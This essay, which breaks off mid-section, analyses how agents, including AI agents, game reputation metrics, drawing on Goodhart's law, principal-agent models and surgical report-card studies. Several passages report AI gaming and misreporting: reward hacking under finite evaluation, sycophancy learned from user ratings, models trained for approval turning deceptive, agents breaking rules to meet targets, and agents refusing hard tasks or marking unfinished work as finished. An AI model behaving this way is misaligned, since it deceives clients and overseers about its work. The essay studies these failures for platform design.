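# Agents that optimize a single metric in a reputation system, and how minimums on several metrics limit the damage

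## What a reputation score is and why an agent would target it

A reputation system "collects, distributes, and aggregates feedback about participants' past behavior" (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000, *Reputation systems*). The participants may be people or firms, and strangers use the combined record to decide whom to deal with. In a small town, a trader's standing in the church or the civic club served as a pledge of good conduct. On the internet, buyers and sellers usually never meet and may not know each other's names, so buyers rely on the record instead.

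An *agent* is a person, firm or AI system that does work and receives a score for it. A *metric* is one measured quantity, such as completion rate, response time or number of reviews. A *reputation score* is a number or tier that a platform computes from one or more metrics. Clients or the platform use it to choose agents.

The auction site eBay is a familiar example with human agents. As Resnick and colleagues describe it, a buyer considering an unknown seller wants to know whether the seller will ship promptly, pack the item properly and send what was described. The buyer can't check any of this before paying, but can see feedback from earlier buyers, which eBay collects after each sale and displays with the seller's name.

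Platforms for AI agents follow the same pattern. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built one called Cairn, on which AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. An agent looks up a score before it uses something and submits a rating afterwards, from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), with optional ratings for qualities such as accuracy, latency and reliability. Cairn then computes

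composite = c × μ + (1 − c) × ½

where μ is an average of the ratings and c is a confidence weight that grows with the amount of recent evidence. For a newcomer with no ratings c is 0 and the composite is 0.5. The average starts from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a single fully negative rating brings μ down to 1/3. With c at 1/4, the composite falls only to 0.458. Ratings also lose half their weight every three days, so an agent has to keep earning its score.

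A score matters to an agent because it can affect how much work the agent gets. Chard and colleagues simulated Cairn and compared random assignment of jobs with two rules that used the score. Under the first, an agent's chance of getting a job was proportional to its composite score. The second gave no jobs to agents that scored below 0.5 or had too little evidence behind them. Because agents without work get no new ratings, the second rule made the system much worse at identifying agents that always gave wrong answers. On a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, the system's accuracy at this task fell from 1.00 under random assignment to 0.07 under the second rule.

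### Three metrics and what they stand for

Completion rate is the share of accepted tasks that an agent finishes. Platforms use it as a stand-in for competence and reliability. Response time is the time between a client's request and the agent's reply, and a short one is supposed to indicate an attentive agent. Review count is the number of reviews clients have left. It stands for experience and for the amount of evidence behind the average rating shown next to it.

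All three have counterparts in ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these registries held over 150,000 feedback records by May 2026. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* for developers lists success rate and response time among the labels for such feedback, and an early draft of the standard from Ethereum has a function that returns the number of feedback entries and their average.

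Each metric is easy to record, which is much of its appeal, but each measures something slightly different from what the client cares about. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) retells a medical example in which this gap was wide. Two researchers searched electronic health records for factors that predict a stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest predictors, which makes no medical sense. The records identified a stroke only if the person had access to care, went to a doctor, got the right tests and received a billing code for stroke, so the model had largely learned to find people who use a lot of health care.

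Reputation metrics measure quality only indirectly. A completion rate counts tasks that someone marked as finished. Response time measures how quickly an agent replies, whether or not the reply is useful. A review count includes only the clients who chose to write one, perhaps because the agent asked them to. These gaps may do little harm while nobody has a reason to exploit them, and the metric can be a decent guide to quality. When jobs depend on the metric, agents have a reason to exploit the gaps.

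### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s central banks began to set policy by the quantity of money, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart remarked on this at a conference in Sydney that July and proposed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, lists his *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first reference to the law.

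Most people quote Goodhart's law as the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) restated it, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her paper, *'Improving ratings'*, is about the audit of British universities. McIntyre (2000) points out that she was following an essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin.

"Law" is a generous word for it. Goodhart told the story himself in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, which a central-banking blog reposted in 2018, and there he calls the remark a humorous throwaway line that rested on limited observation. It gives no indication of how far a measure will degrade, or how fast, or by what mechanism. Someone designing a score needs the mechanism most of all. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four (the reputation examples here are invented):

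- *Regressional*: whoever selects for a high score also selects for luck and measurement error, so the top-scoring agents are on average less good than their scores suggest.
- *Extremal*: at extreme values the relationship seen among ordinary agents no longer holds, as when a reply within the hour indicates an attentive agent but a reply within one second indicates an automatic message.
- *Causal*: the platform's own intervention breaks the link between the metric and its goal, for instance when it closes old tasks automatically and completion rates rise without any client being better off.
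- *Adversarial*: an agent with goals of its own exploits the metric, for instance by turning away hard tasks.

The regressional variant can occur without any misbehavior, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. In the simplest model, the metric equals true quality plus random noise. If quality and noise follow bell curves with the same spread, an agent who scores 20 points above average has an expected quality only 10 points above average. A designer who knows the size of the noise can correct for this. Adversarial cases are harder because the agent introduces the error, so it is no longer random.

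El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the metric further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal. The strong form is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that very large errors are more common. Their result concerns optimizing a metric without limit, so it applies only loosely to reputation scores, but it suggests that a review count, which has no upper bound, is more worrying than a completion rate, which cannot exceed 100 percent.

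### How an agent comes to optimize its score

Some agents game a score deliberately. For example, a freelancer realizes that failing a job lowers their ranking more than refusing it, and starts refusing anything difficult. Economists model this choice as dividing limited effort between things the score measures and things it misses.

An AI agent can get to the same behavior through training, which adjusts a model's parameters to make a number, the cost function, as low as possible. Thomas and Uminsky conclude that in deep learning a measure is the target by definition. They mention a re-creation of the Go-playing program AlphaGo in which the computer player learned to pass forever once passing was allowed. This behavior can be explained without attributing a motive to the program. If a developer trains an agent on completion rates or client ratings, training will reinforce whatever raises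 them, including habits the developer would have rejected on sight.

A platform that selects agents by score can end up using only those that take easy tasks, even if no agent tries to raise its score. Suppose a platform has 100 equally skilled agents, each of which finishes 95 percent of the easy tasks it takes and 70 percent of the hard ones. Fifty of them take whatever arrives, half easy and half hard, so their completion rate is 82.5 percent. The other fifty have only ever taken easy tasks, perhaps because their makers built them for those, so their rate is 95 percent. If the platform then sends all jobs to the fifty agents with the highest rates, every agent that accepts hard tasks stops getting work. No agent has changed its behavior, and none needs to know that a score exists. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise argue that a regulator who admits only cases above some threshold on a metric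 can produce the regressional and extremal effects without anyone reacting to the rule.

*Distortion* means a change in behavior that raises the score without a matching gain for clients. In the invented case, the pool of agents at work changed, though no single agent did anything new. A client with a hard task is as badly off as if all of them had schemed. Only the freelancer's route involves intent, so the score may still be distorted even if an investigation finds no bad faith. The remedy also depends on the route. A warning or a penalty can change the mind of someone who is choosing, but it doesn't change a training objective or a selection rule, which the developer or the platform has to rewrite.

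### Distortion within the rules, and fraud

An agent can distort its score without falsifying any record. *Task selection*, also called cherry-picking or cream-skimming, means choosing or refusing tasks by their effect on the score, for example by favoring easy ones. *Selective solicitation* means asking for reviews only from clients who are likely to praise, though each review may be honest. Fraud makes the record false, as when an agent marks unfinished work as finished or posts reviews of jobs that never took place. A *Sybil reviewer* is one of many accounts that the same party runs to post reviews as if they were independent.

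Thomas and Uminsky give examples of both from public services. When England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff for the emergency room, and some kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances. These hospitals changed how they used staff and handled patients to improve the number. In several American states, where student test scores had become the main measure of teachers, teachers and principals committed fraud by altering the scores. This also harmed honest colleagues, because a teacher who inherited a class with inflated scores could lose her job when the scores fell back to normal.

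It isn't always clear whether someone has exploited the rules or falsified the data. Some English hospitals put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds, which could be considered either. Official figures showed that 90 percent of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients in a survey reported the same. A gap like that shows there is a problem with the number, but not whether it came from exploiting the rules or from false entries.

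The distinction between fraud and task selection matters mostly for defense. A platform can detect fraud by checking records against evidence, such as proof of payment for each review. Even perfect checking wouldn't detect task selection, because the records are true. A test of a reputation score therefore has to look for both fraud and task selection.

### Floors and compensatory scores

Using several metrics is an obvious response, and Thomas and Uminsky recommend it. They quote the management scholar Andrew Likierman's view that several metrics are much harder to game at once than one, with the example of the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria. They also advise against combining the metrics into a single score. A platform that ranks agents can hardly follow this advice, because either the platform, through its formula,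 or the client has to weigh a fast agent against a thorough one.

The common formula is a weighted average, which is a *compensatory score*, meaning that a high value on one metric makes up for a low value on another. For example, two hypothetical agents might be scored from 0 to 100 on completion, speed and reviews. The first scores 75 on all three. The second replies instantly and has plenty of reviews but abandons most of its tasks, so it scores 30 for completion, 100 for speed and 95 for reviews. With equal weights, both agents get an overall score of 75.

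A *floor* is a minimum that an agent must meet on one metric to get a high overall score. With a floor of 60 on completion, the second agent's speed and reviews can no longer earn it a high score. Cairn's filter at 0.5 instead sets a minimum on the combined score, which an agent can meet while doing very badly on one component.

When every metric has a minimum, the weakest metric limits the whole score. Here, *floor effect* means that limit. Psychologists use the phrase for an unrelated effect, in which test scores bunch at the bottom of a scale because the test is too hard to tell the weaker candidates apart.

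## Predicting how an agent responds when one number counts

To predict how an agent will respond to a score, a designer has to ask what else the agent could do with its time. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduced the standard economic model of this problem. In the model, an agent works for a principal, who benefits from the work (here, a client). The agent divides its attention among several tasks, or among several aspects of one task. The principal can measure only some of these, and can tie pay only to those measurements.

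Their main example comes from a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test, and argued that a fixed wage would be better. In the model, both sides are partly right, because tying pay to a metric affects both how hard an agent works and where it directs its attention.

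The best strength for the reward depends on which effect is larger. With one measured and one unmeasured task, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula amounts to

reward per unit = (B₁ − s × B₂) / (1 + R)

B₁ and B₂ are what the principal gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The number s is the amount of unmeasured effort the agent drops for each extra unit of measured effort. R is a risk term that grows with the noise in the metric and the agent's dislike of uncertain pay. The formula assumes that the agent does some unmeasured work without being paid for it, as most teachers do.

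This example uses invented values of 3 for B₁ and 4 for B₂ and ignores risk. If the two tasks don't compete for attention, s is 0 and the best reward is 3, the full value of the measured work. If each extra unit of measured work reduces the other work by half a unit, the best reward falls to 1. If the reduction is three quarters of a unit, the best reward is 0. With larger reductions the formula gives a negative reward, but an agent can usually lower its measured performance without effort, so in practice the best choice is no reward. The measured work is still valuable in all these cases, and the metric may be perfectly accurate.

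Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where any reward for the measured task, however small, does harm. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. They assume that the contractor finds an hour of work equally burdensome whichever activity it goes to, that the contractor is content to work a certain number of hours without extra pay, and that the job is worthless if the unmeasured side gets no attention. The best contract is then a fixed fee, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

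Suppose a writer is content to work 10 hours for a fixed fee, and the value of a report equals the hours of research multiplied by the hours of writing. Under the fixed fee, the writer doesn't care how the hours are divided, so the client can ask for five of each and get a value of 25. If the client then adds a small bonus per page, an hour of writing pays more than an hour of research, so the writer spends all the hours writing. Even if the writer works 12 hours to earn a larger bonus, the report's value is 0 × 12 = 0.

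Few real jobs are this extreme, but contracts seem to follow the pattern. Home remodeling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to commercial buyers being better able to specify and check quality. They also cite Anderson and Schmittlein's study of electronic-component makers, which found that the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent representatives on commission was how hard the firm found it to measure each person's sales. This evidence is about which contracts firms choose and doesn't directly show agents shifting their attention.

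In a reputation system, the reward for a higher score is usually more work rather than a bonus, so the incentive is strong when an agent's chance of getting a job rises steeply with its score. A platform can weaken that incentive by showing broad tiers instead of exact ranks, or by assigning some jobs at random. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should group easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and reward performance more strongly in the first. By the same reasoning, a platform could assign easily checked work by score, and give the score much less influence over who gets other work.

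### How much value a metric can reach

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay based on something other than the principal's objective generally falls short of the best possible result, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, reduced the quality of a metric to two properties, distortion and risk. Risk comes from noise. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the metric and what raises the principal's value, and it causes distorted behavior.

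An angle measures the size of the mismatch. In an invented example, an agent puts effort a into finishing tasks and effort b into checking the results. The value to the client is 3a + 4b, and the effort costs the agent (a² + b²)/2. The total gain is the value minus this cost. Payments cancel out because they only move money from the client to the agent.

The ideal effort levels maximize 3a + 4b − (a² + b²)/2. Each kind of effort should rise until its marginal cost equals its marginal value, which gives a = 3 and b = 4. The value is then 9 + 16 = 25, the cost is (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5, and the gain is 12.5.

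Suppose the score counts only a, and each point is worth w to the agent. The agent maximizes wa − (a² + b²)/2, so it chooses a = w and b = 0. The gain is then 3w − w²/2. Its maximum, at w = 3, is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, which is 36 percent of the ideal.

If the score is a + b instead, the agent chooses a = b = w. The gain is 7w − w², which peaks at 24.5 − 12.25 = 12.25 when w = 3.5, or 98 percent of the ideal. The score weights finishing and checking equally even though checking is worth more to the client, but this error reduces the gain by only 2 percent.

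In general, write the client's values as an arrow f, here (3, 4), and the weights in the score as an arrow g. The agent's effort is w times g, so the gain is w(f·g) − w²|g|²/2. With the best w, the gain is (f·g)²/(2|g|²), which is the ideal gain |f|²/2 multiplied by cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the arrows. For the score that counts only a, cos θ is 3/5, so the gain is 0.36 of the ideal. For a + b, cos θ is 7/(5√2), and the gain is 0.98 of the ideal. The calculation needs units in which every kind of effort is equally hard for the agent, so a designer has to know something about how hard each kind is, as well as what the client values.

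A metric can correlate strongly with client value in past data even when the angle between them is large. Suppose that before the score existed, all agents divided their effort between finishing and checking in the ratio 3 to 4 and differed only in how much they worked. Finishing would then correlate perfectly with client value in the records. If the platform made finishing the score, agents would stop checking, and the gain would be at most 36 percent of the ideal. A high correlation in old records therefore doesn't show that a metric is safe to reward. The designer needs to know what an agent would do to raise it.

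The reward can also be too strong. When the score counts only a, the gain falls to zero at w = 6 and is negative above that, because the agent's extra effort costs more than it is worth to the client. An employer can choose w, but a reputation platform controls it only partly, because the market determines how much a place at the top of the list is worth.

In this example, the agent neglects checking because nothing rewards it, and effort on finishing doesn't make checking any harder. When the two tasks compete for the same hours and the agent would have done some checking without a reward, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding the score also takes away checking that clients used to get for free.

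### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026) apply this model to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting gaps in an evaluation, without doing what the designer wanted. They claim it will occur under any finite evaluation, whatever the training method.

In the model, an output has N qualities, the evaluation covers only K of them, and the agent has limited effort. Each quality has a true value w to the principal. The agent behaves as if an unscored quality had the weight (1 − λ)w and a scored one had λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the quality's weight in the evaluation. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the principal's real interests, drives the agent's behavior. The added term λr shifts effort from unscored to scored qualities, so the principal gets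 less than the ideal.

For example, suppose a client values accuracy, speed and clarity equally, with a weight of 1 each. The score gives accuracy a weight of 2 and speed a weight of 5, and leaves out clarity. If λ is one half, the agent acts on weights of 1.5 for accuracy, 3 for speed and 0.5 for clarity. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent's effort is proportional to the squares of these weights. Speed gets 78 percent of the effort, accuracy 20 percent and clarity 2 percent, instead of the ideal third each.

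Wang and Huang propose predicting such shifts before deployment with an index that divides the agent's effective weight on a quality by the quality's true value. They state that a scored quality with an index above 1 will get too much effort, but the example contradicts this. Accuracy has an index of 1.5 and still gets less than its third of the budget, because speed takes so much. A designer can still use the index to rank qualities of equal value by their risk of neglect.

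The claim of inevitability depends on a similar shortcut. The paper's axiom is only that the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the quality of the work. The formula for the agent's weights rests on the stronger assumption that the evaluation omits some qualities entirely. But a single number can depend on every quality. In the invented example above, the score 3a + 4b depends on both kinds of effort, and an agent that maximizes it delivers the full 12.5.

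Wang and Huang consider an evaluator that gives one overall score, and argue that it lets the agent optimize in only one direction and leaves all others uncontrolled. But one direction is enough if it is the direction of client value, and a nearby direction such as a + b achieves most of that value. In practice no platform knows the exact weights or can observe every quality, so a designer can safely expect some distortion, but can't tell from the proof whether the loss will be 2 percent or 64 percent.

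Wang and Huang's theorem measures loss against an ideal that a platform can rarely achieve. Rewarding *a* alone produces a gain of 4.5 out of a possible 12.5, but without any reward the same agent would do nothing and the gain would be zero. In the writer's case, the distorted score is worse than no score. Which is worse depends on what the agent would do unrewarded, and the theorem doesn't address this. Wang and Huang concede that the damage shrinks when effort on a scored quality also improves an unscored one, and they leave experiments to future work.

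The argument about tools is more useful to a designer. An agent with T tools can misuse each tool and can also combine any pair of them badly, so the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of T. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 10 + 45 = 55 qualities and 20 tools give 20 + 190 = 210. If a platform adds five checks for each tool, its coverage falls from 50 of 55 qualities to 100 of 210, even though its spending doubles. This count treats all qualities as equally important, so the actual loss may be much smaller, but coverage plausibly falls when agents gain tools faster than their evaluators gain tests.

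### When more optimization is useless and when it is harmful

If a score is somewhat distorted, a platform still has to decide how strongly to select on it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the metric as the true goal plus an error and examine the candidates with the highest metric. They do this to distinguish the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which selecting on the metric becomes useless, from the strong form, in which it becomes harmful.

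One of their theorems illustrates the weak effect. True quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Errors only inflate the metric, and they follow an exponential distribution, so small errors are common and large ones are increasingly rare. If the average error is 0.25, a platform that picks agents at random gets an average quality of 0.5, and one that picks the top quarter by score gets about 0.77. A platform that picks the top one in a thousand also gets about 0.77, because within the top quarter a higher score reflects only a larger error.

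When quality and the score's errors both follow a bell curve, stricter selection keeps helping, though the correlation between score and quality among the top agents slowly shrinks. For errors with a longer tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the fraction selected should be no smaller than roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal over all candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, a platform should select at least about the top half. With 0.99, the minimum is 14 percent. Safely selecting only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995, and I know of no reputation score with a correlation that high.

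*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is unrelated to the goal. It also adds a benign case, in which the metric loses its correlation with the goal among the top candidates but their average quality keeps rising. This happens when quality and error both follow bell curves and quality varies more than error, whether or not the two are related.

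The strong effect appears in an example where very large errors are common and the largest ones tend to go with low quality. Selecting on the metric then mostly selects for error, and so for bad agents. As the threshold m rises, the average quality of the selected agents falls toward zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b describes how quickly large errors become rare. Doubling an already high threshold cuts average quality to a quarter if b = 3 and to an eighth if b = 4. Quality therefore falls faster when extreme errors are rarer, the opposite of what the results for errors unrelated to quality would suggest.

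The two papers define a strong effect slightly differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect strong whenever higher scores go with lower quality among the top candidates, while Majka and El-Mhamdi call it strong only when quality falls to its minimum. In both papers, the frequency of large errors is decisive, and Majka and El-Mhamdi show that it also matters who makes them.

This second condition is more worrying for a reputation score. Agents that spend time inflating their scores have less time for the work, and good agents have less need to inflate, so large errors in the score and poor work will tend to come from the same agents. Neither paper models agents that react to the selection rule, and both describe what happens at very high thresholds, so their figures indicate the direction of the risk but can't be used to set a cutoff for a particular platform.

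### Whether AI agents respond to scores

These predictions assume that the agent responds to rewards. For AI systems, the evidence for this assumption depends on whether the score reaches them through training, competition for work or the wording of a prompt.

The evidence from training is the most direct. In Wang and Huang's model, a system trained on human ratings becomes sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily, if raters can't reliably tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing wrong one. OpenAI described such a case in 2025, after it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. It put part of the blame on a new training signal taken from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the update included other changes too, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

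*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the same mechanism by training language models to win the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became more persuasive, but they also produced more deceptive or false content, even when instructed to stay truthful. The simulated audiences were also language models, and human audiences may reward different behavior.

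In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a gig market where AI agents bid for jobs or skip a round to train a skill. Each agent has a hidden skill level and a public reputation that gives more weight to recent performance. The platform ranks bids by a combination of reputation and price. In one set of markets, eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed over 100 rounds with 16 jobs each.

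The models used different strategies to win work. GPT-OSS-120B took the largest share of the market, 15.0 percent, with winning bids that averaged 55 percent of the client's budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained in 13 percent of rounds and took 10.9 percent. Reputation alone wasn't enough to win a large share. One of the fixed strategies, which always chose the jobs with the highest budgets, had almost the same average reputation as GPT-OSS-120B (3.33 and 3.34 out of 5) but took only 5.2 percent of the market.

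The agents also lowered their bids when Chiu and colleagues changed the ranking formula, raising the weight on price from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowering the weight on reputation correspondingly. Agents whose prompt told them to reason about their own skills, their rivals and the long term cut their bids from 93 to 62 percent of the budget. Agents with standard prompts cut theirs from 91 to 67 percent. Nobody retrained the models between these runs; they responded to what they could observe of the market.

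Chiu and colleagues also compared agents paid a flat fee with agents paid in proportion to the quality they delivered. Across the market variants they tried, average client utility rose from 0.31 under flat fees to 0.66 under performance pay. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because the simulation measures delivered quality directly and agents have no unmeasured work to neglect. For the same reason, the simulation can't show whether agents would distort a flawed score. Agents can't manipulate feedback in it, and Chiu and colleagues mention reputation gaming only as something they didn't study in depth.

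### An experiment on wording

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, reports an experiment that seems to suggest the opposite. Su gave language models 60 tasks with answers that a program could check: scheduling meetings, combining data from tables, answering questions from documents and planning steps that depend on one another. Half the runs used a neutral prompt. The other half added a message about competition, which made a bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success. Su tested each prompt with two ways of allocating resources, for 240 runs in total.

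Under the basic allocation, the models solved 90.0 percent of the tasks with the neutral prompt and 86.7 percent with the incentive message, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). Under the richer allocation, they solved every task with either prompt. Su concludes that text is not an incentive if it changes neither what an agent can do nor what it receives.

The experiment is too small to give that conclusion much support. The p-value comes from comparing the same 60 tasks under two wordings, but according to Su, only the 15 scheduling tasks were hard enough to show an effect. The success rates on those were 60 and 53 percent, a difference of one task. Even if the message had changed five of the 15 results, all in the same direction, a paired test would have given a p-value of about 0.06. The data are compatible with no effect or a fairly large one.

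The tasks also gave the models little to gain by cheating, because a program checked each answer and a model could pass only by solving the task. The models' claims of success almost always matched the truth, but Su notes that results might differ on longer tasks where an agent controls its own reporting. ODCV-Bench, a 2025 benchmark from Li, Fung and colleagues, covers that kind of situation by giving agents a performance target in a simulated workplace where breaking a rule makes the target easier to reach. Many of the models tested broke rules. A target in a prompt can therefore matter a great deal when a shortcut exists, even if it has no effect on a model that is already trying its best on a scheduling problem.

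Su contrasts the failed message with the richer allocation, which raised success on the scheduling tasks from 60 to 100 percent at 4.8 times the cost. But that allocation sent the valuable tasks to a larger model, let it reason for longer, and allowed a second attempt after a failure. The result shows that a stronger system with a retry solves more problems, not that the original agent worked harder because of a reward. A simulation supports Su's theoretical part, which includes a bound on how often false claims can benefit an agent, but Su wrote the agent's response to incentives into the simulation's code.

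### Prompts, training signals and market selection

Separating the three routes makes these results easier to reconcile. A prompt changes the input to a trained model. Its effect lasts as long as the text stays in the context, and the size of the effect depends on what earlier training made the model sensitive to. Useful instructions can have a large effect even if exhortation has none. When Chiu and colleagues ran GPT-5 with different prompts, agents told to reason about skills, rivals and long-term plans won 14.3 percent of the market, compared with 9.7 percent for agents told only to think step by step.

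A training signal changes the model itself, so the behavior persists even when the prompt doesn't mention the score. *Moloch's Bargain* suggests that it also persists when the prompt tells the model to be honest.

Market selection changes only which agents get the work, as in the earlier example of a hundred equally skilled agents. Testing agents individually would therefore reveal nothing wrong. Selection becomes training when developers study the winners and build the next version to resemble them.

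A platform can test the effects of prompts, training and selection separately. For prompts, it can run the same model on the same tasks, all of which offer a shortcut, with and without mentioning the score. For training, it can give identical prompts to versions of a model from before and after the score became part of the training data, and compare their responses. For selection, it can assign a random share of jobs without regard to agents' scores and compare the results for clients with those from the agents it would have chosen by score.

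## Testing a completion score for avoided and falsely finished tasks

An agent can raise its completion rate without doing better work. It can refuse hard tasks, which keeps likely failures out of the count, or report unfinished tasks as done, which gets failures counted as successes.

In an invented example, an agent has 100 hours to fill. Easy tasks take 1 hour, succeed 98 percent of the time and are worth 1 to the client. Hard tasks take 4 hours, succeed 80 percent of the time and are worth 8.

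| | Only easy tasks | Only hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks accepted | 100 | 25 |
| Tasks finished | 98 | 20 |
| Completion rate | 98% | 80% |
| Value to clients | 98 | 160 |
| Other agents' rate on the same kind of task | 95% | 70% |
| Agent's rate divided by other agents' rate | 1.03 | 1.14 |

The agent gets a higher completion rate from easy tasks, although hard tasks produce 63 percent more value. Dividing each rate by other agents' completion rate on the same kind of task gives hard tasks the higher score.

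Taking on another task raises an agent's expected completion rate only if its chance of success on that task is higher than its current rate. An agent at 98 percent therefore protects its score by refusing any task it is less than 98 percent sure of completing. For clients, an hour of easy work is worth 0.98, so a four-hour hard task is a better use of time whenever its chance of success is above 49 percent. Refusing the hard task is right when that chance is below 49 percent, but between 49 and 98 percent, refusing helps the agent's score and leaves clients worse off.

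If the agent that takes only hard tasks falsely marks its five failures as finished, its completion rate rises to 100 percent and its ratio to 1.43. The value stays at 160, or drops if clients rely on the unfinished work.

### Surgeons with published death rates

The best-known evidence on refusing hard cases comes from heart surgery. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate among bypass patients, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing similar "report cards" in November 1992.

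*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why surgeons might still avoid very sick patients. Surgeons know more about a patient than any database does, so they can pick patients who are healthier than their records suggest. Weak surgeons do almost as well as good ones on healthy patients, so they can hide the difference by treating mostly healthy patients. A few unlucky deaths can also ruin a score based on a small number of operations, so a cautious surgeon avoids unpredictable cases.

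The third reason applies strongly to the invented agent. An agent exactly as good as the others, with a 70 percent chance of finishing each hard task, would finish 15 or fewer out of 25 about one time in five by luck alone. Its completion rate would then be 60 percent or less, and its ratio would be at most 0.86.

Dranove and colleagues tested whether surgeons avoided sick patients. They used claims from 1987 to 1994 to Medicare, the US public insurance for the elderly, covering about 970,000 bypass patients and 1.77 million heart attack patients. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states, and bypass patients with heart attack patients. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little choice about whom they admit, whereas most bypass operations are elective and a surgeon can decline. The researchers measured illness by how much hospital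 care a patient had needed in the previous year.

After the report cards appeared, average illness among bypass patients in the two states fell by 3.7 to 5.3 percent relative to other states, while illness among heart attack patients did not fall. Surgeons performed more bypass operations, but all the additional ones went to healthier patients. Sicker heart attack patients also got fewer angioplasties, the main alternative to a bypass, so doctors weren't simply moving them to another treatment. The rate of readmission with heart failure rose about 2.3 percentage points more among the sicker patients than among the healthier ones, against an average rate of 9.4 percent.

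Among patients who had the operation, the only group earlier studies had examined, Dranove and colleagues found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier researchers had credited better care, but Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to the patients being healthier. A completion rate can mislead in the same way, because it counts only the tasks an agent accepted.

Some of the sorting was useful. Teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues treat as a rough stand-in for high quality, took on a sicker mix of heart attack patients. Dranove and colleagues also caution that they observed at most the first four years, and that over a longer period bad surgeons might quit and others might improve.

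Later studies found less selection. Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality*, studied Pennsylvania from 1990 to 1992, when hospitals already had a reason to improve their future report cards but patients could not yet see any. The scheme lowered the death rate among bypass patients by only 0.05 percentage points. They interpret this as a sign of neither better surgery nor patient selection. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since Dranove and colleagues date the effect in Pennsylvania from 1993. Surgeons may have started to choose patients only once the public could read the scores.

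Results from England suggest that surgeons don't always avoid risky patients when death rates are published. In June 2013 the country's health service began to publish death rates for the patients of individual bowel cancer surgeons. *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) covers all 111,431 patients in the national audit diagnosed between April 2011 and March 2015, including those who never had an operation. The share who had major surgery was 63.3 percent before publication and 63.2 percent after. Among patients who had planned surgery, the predicted death rate, which reflects how risky they were, stayed at 2.7 percent. Their actual death rate fell from 2.8 to 2.1 percent, faster than the earlier trend.

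The share of planned-surgery patients whose cancer had spread fell from 9.6 to 7.2 percent, which does look like selection. But the audit changed how it recorded spread in 2013 and the data became less complete, so the fall may come from the records. The audit had also published results for whole hospitals since 2010, so the "before" figures would already include any selection in response to those. Even so, the overall result is good evidence that publishing individual scores doesn't always lead surgeons to avoid hard cases.

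### Job-training agencies that chose their trainees

US job-training programs used performance standards for more than two decades. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 620 local agencies trained poor adults and young people. Each agency had room for only one to three percent of those eligible, so it could choose whom to enroll. The government scored agencies on outcomes such as the share of trainees who had a job 13 weeks after leaving. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) points out that most such standards measured trainees' outcomes rather than how much the training improved them. An agency could therefore score well by enrolling people who would have found work anyway.

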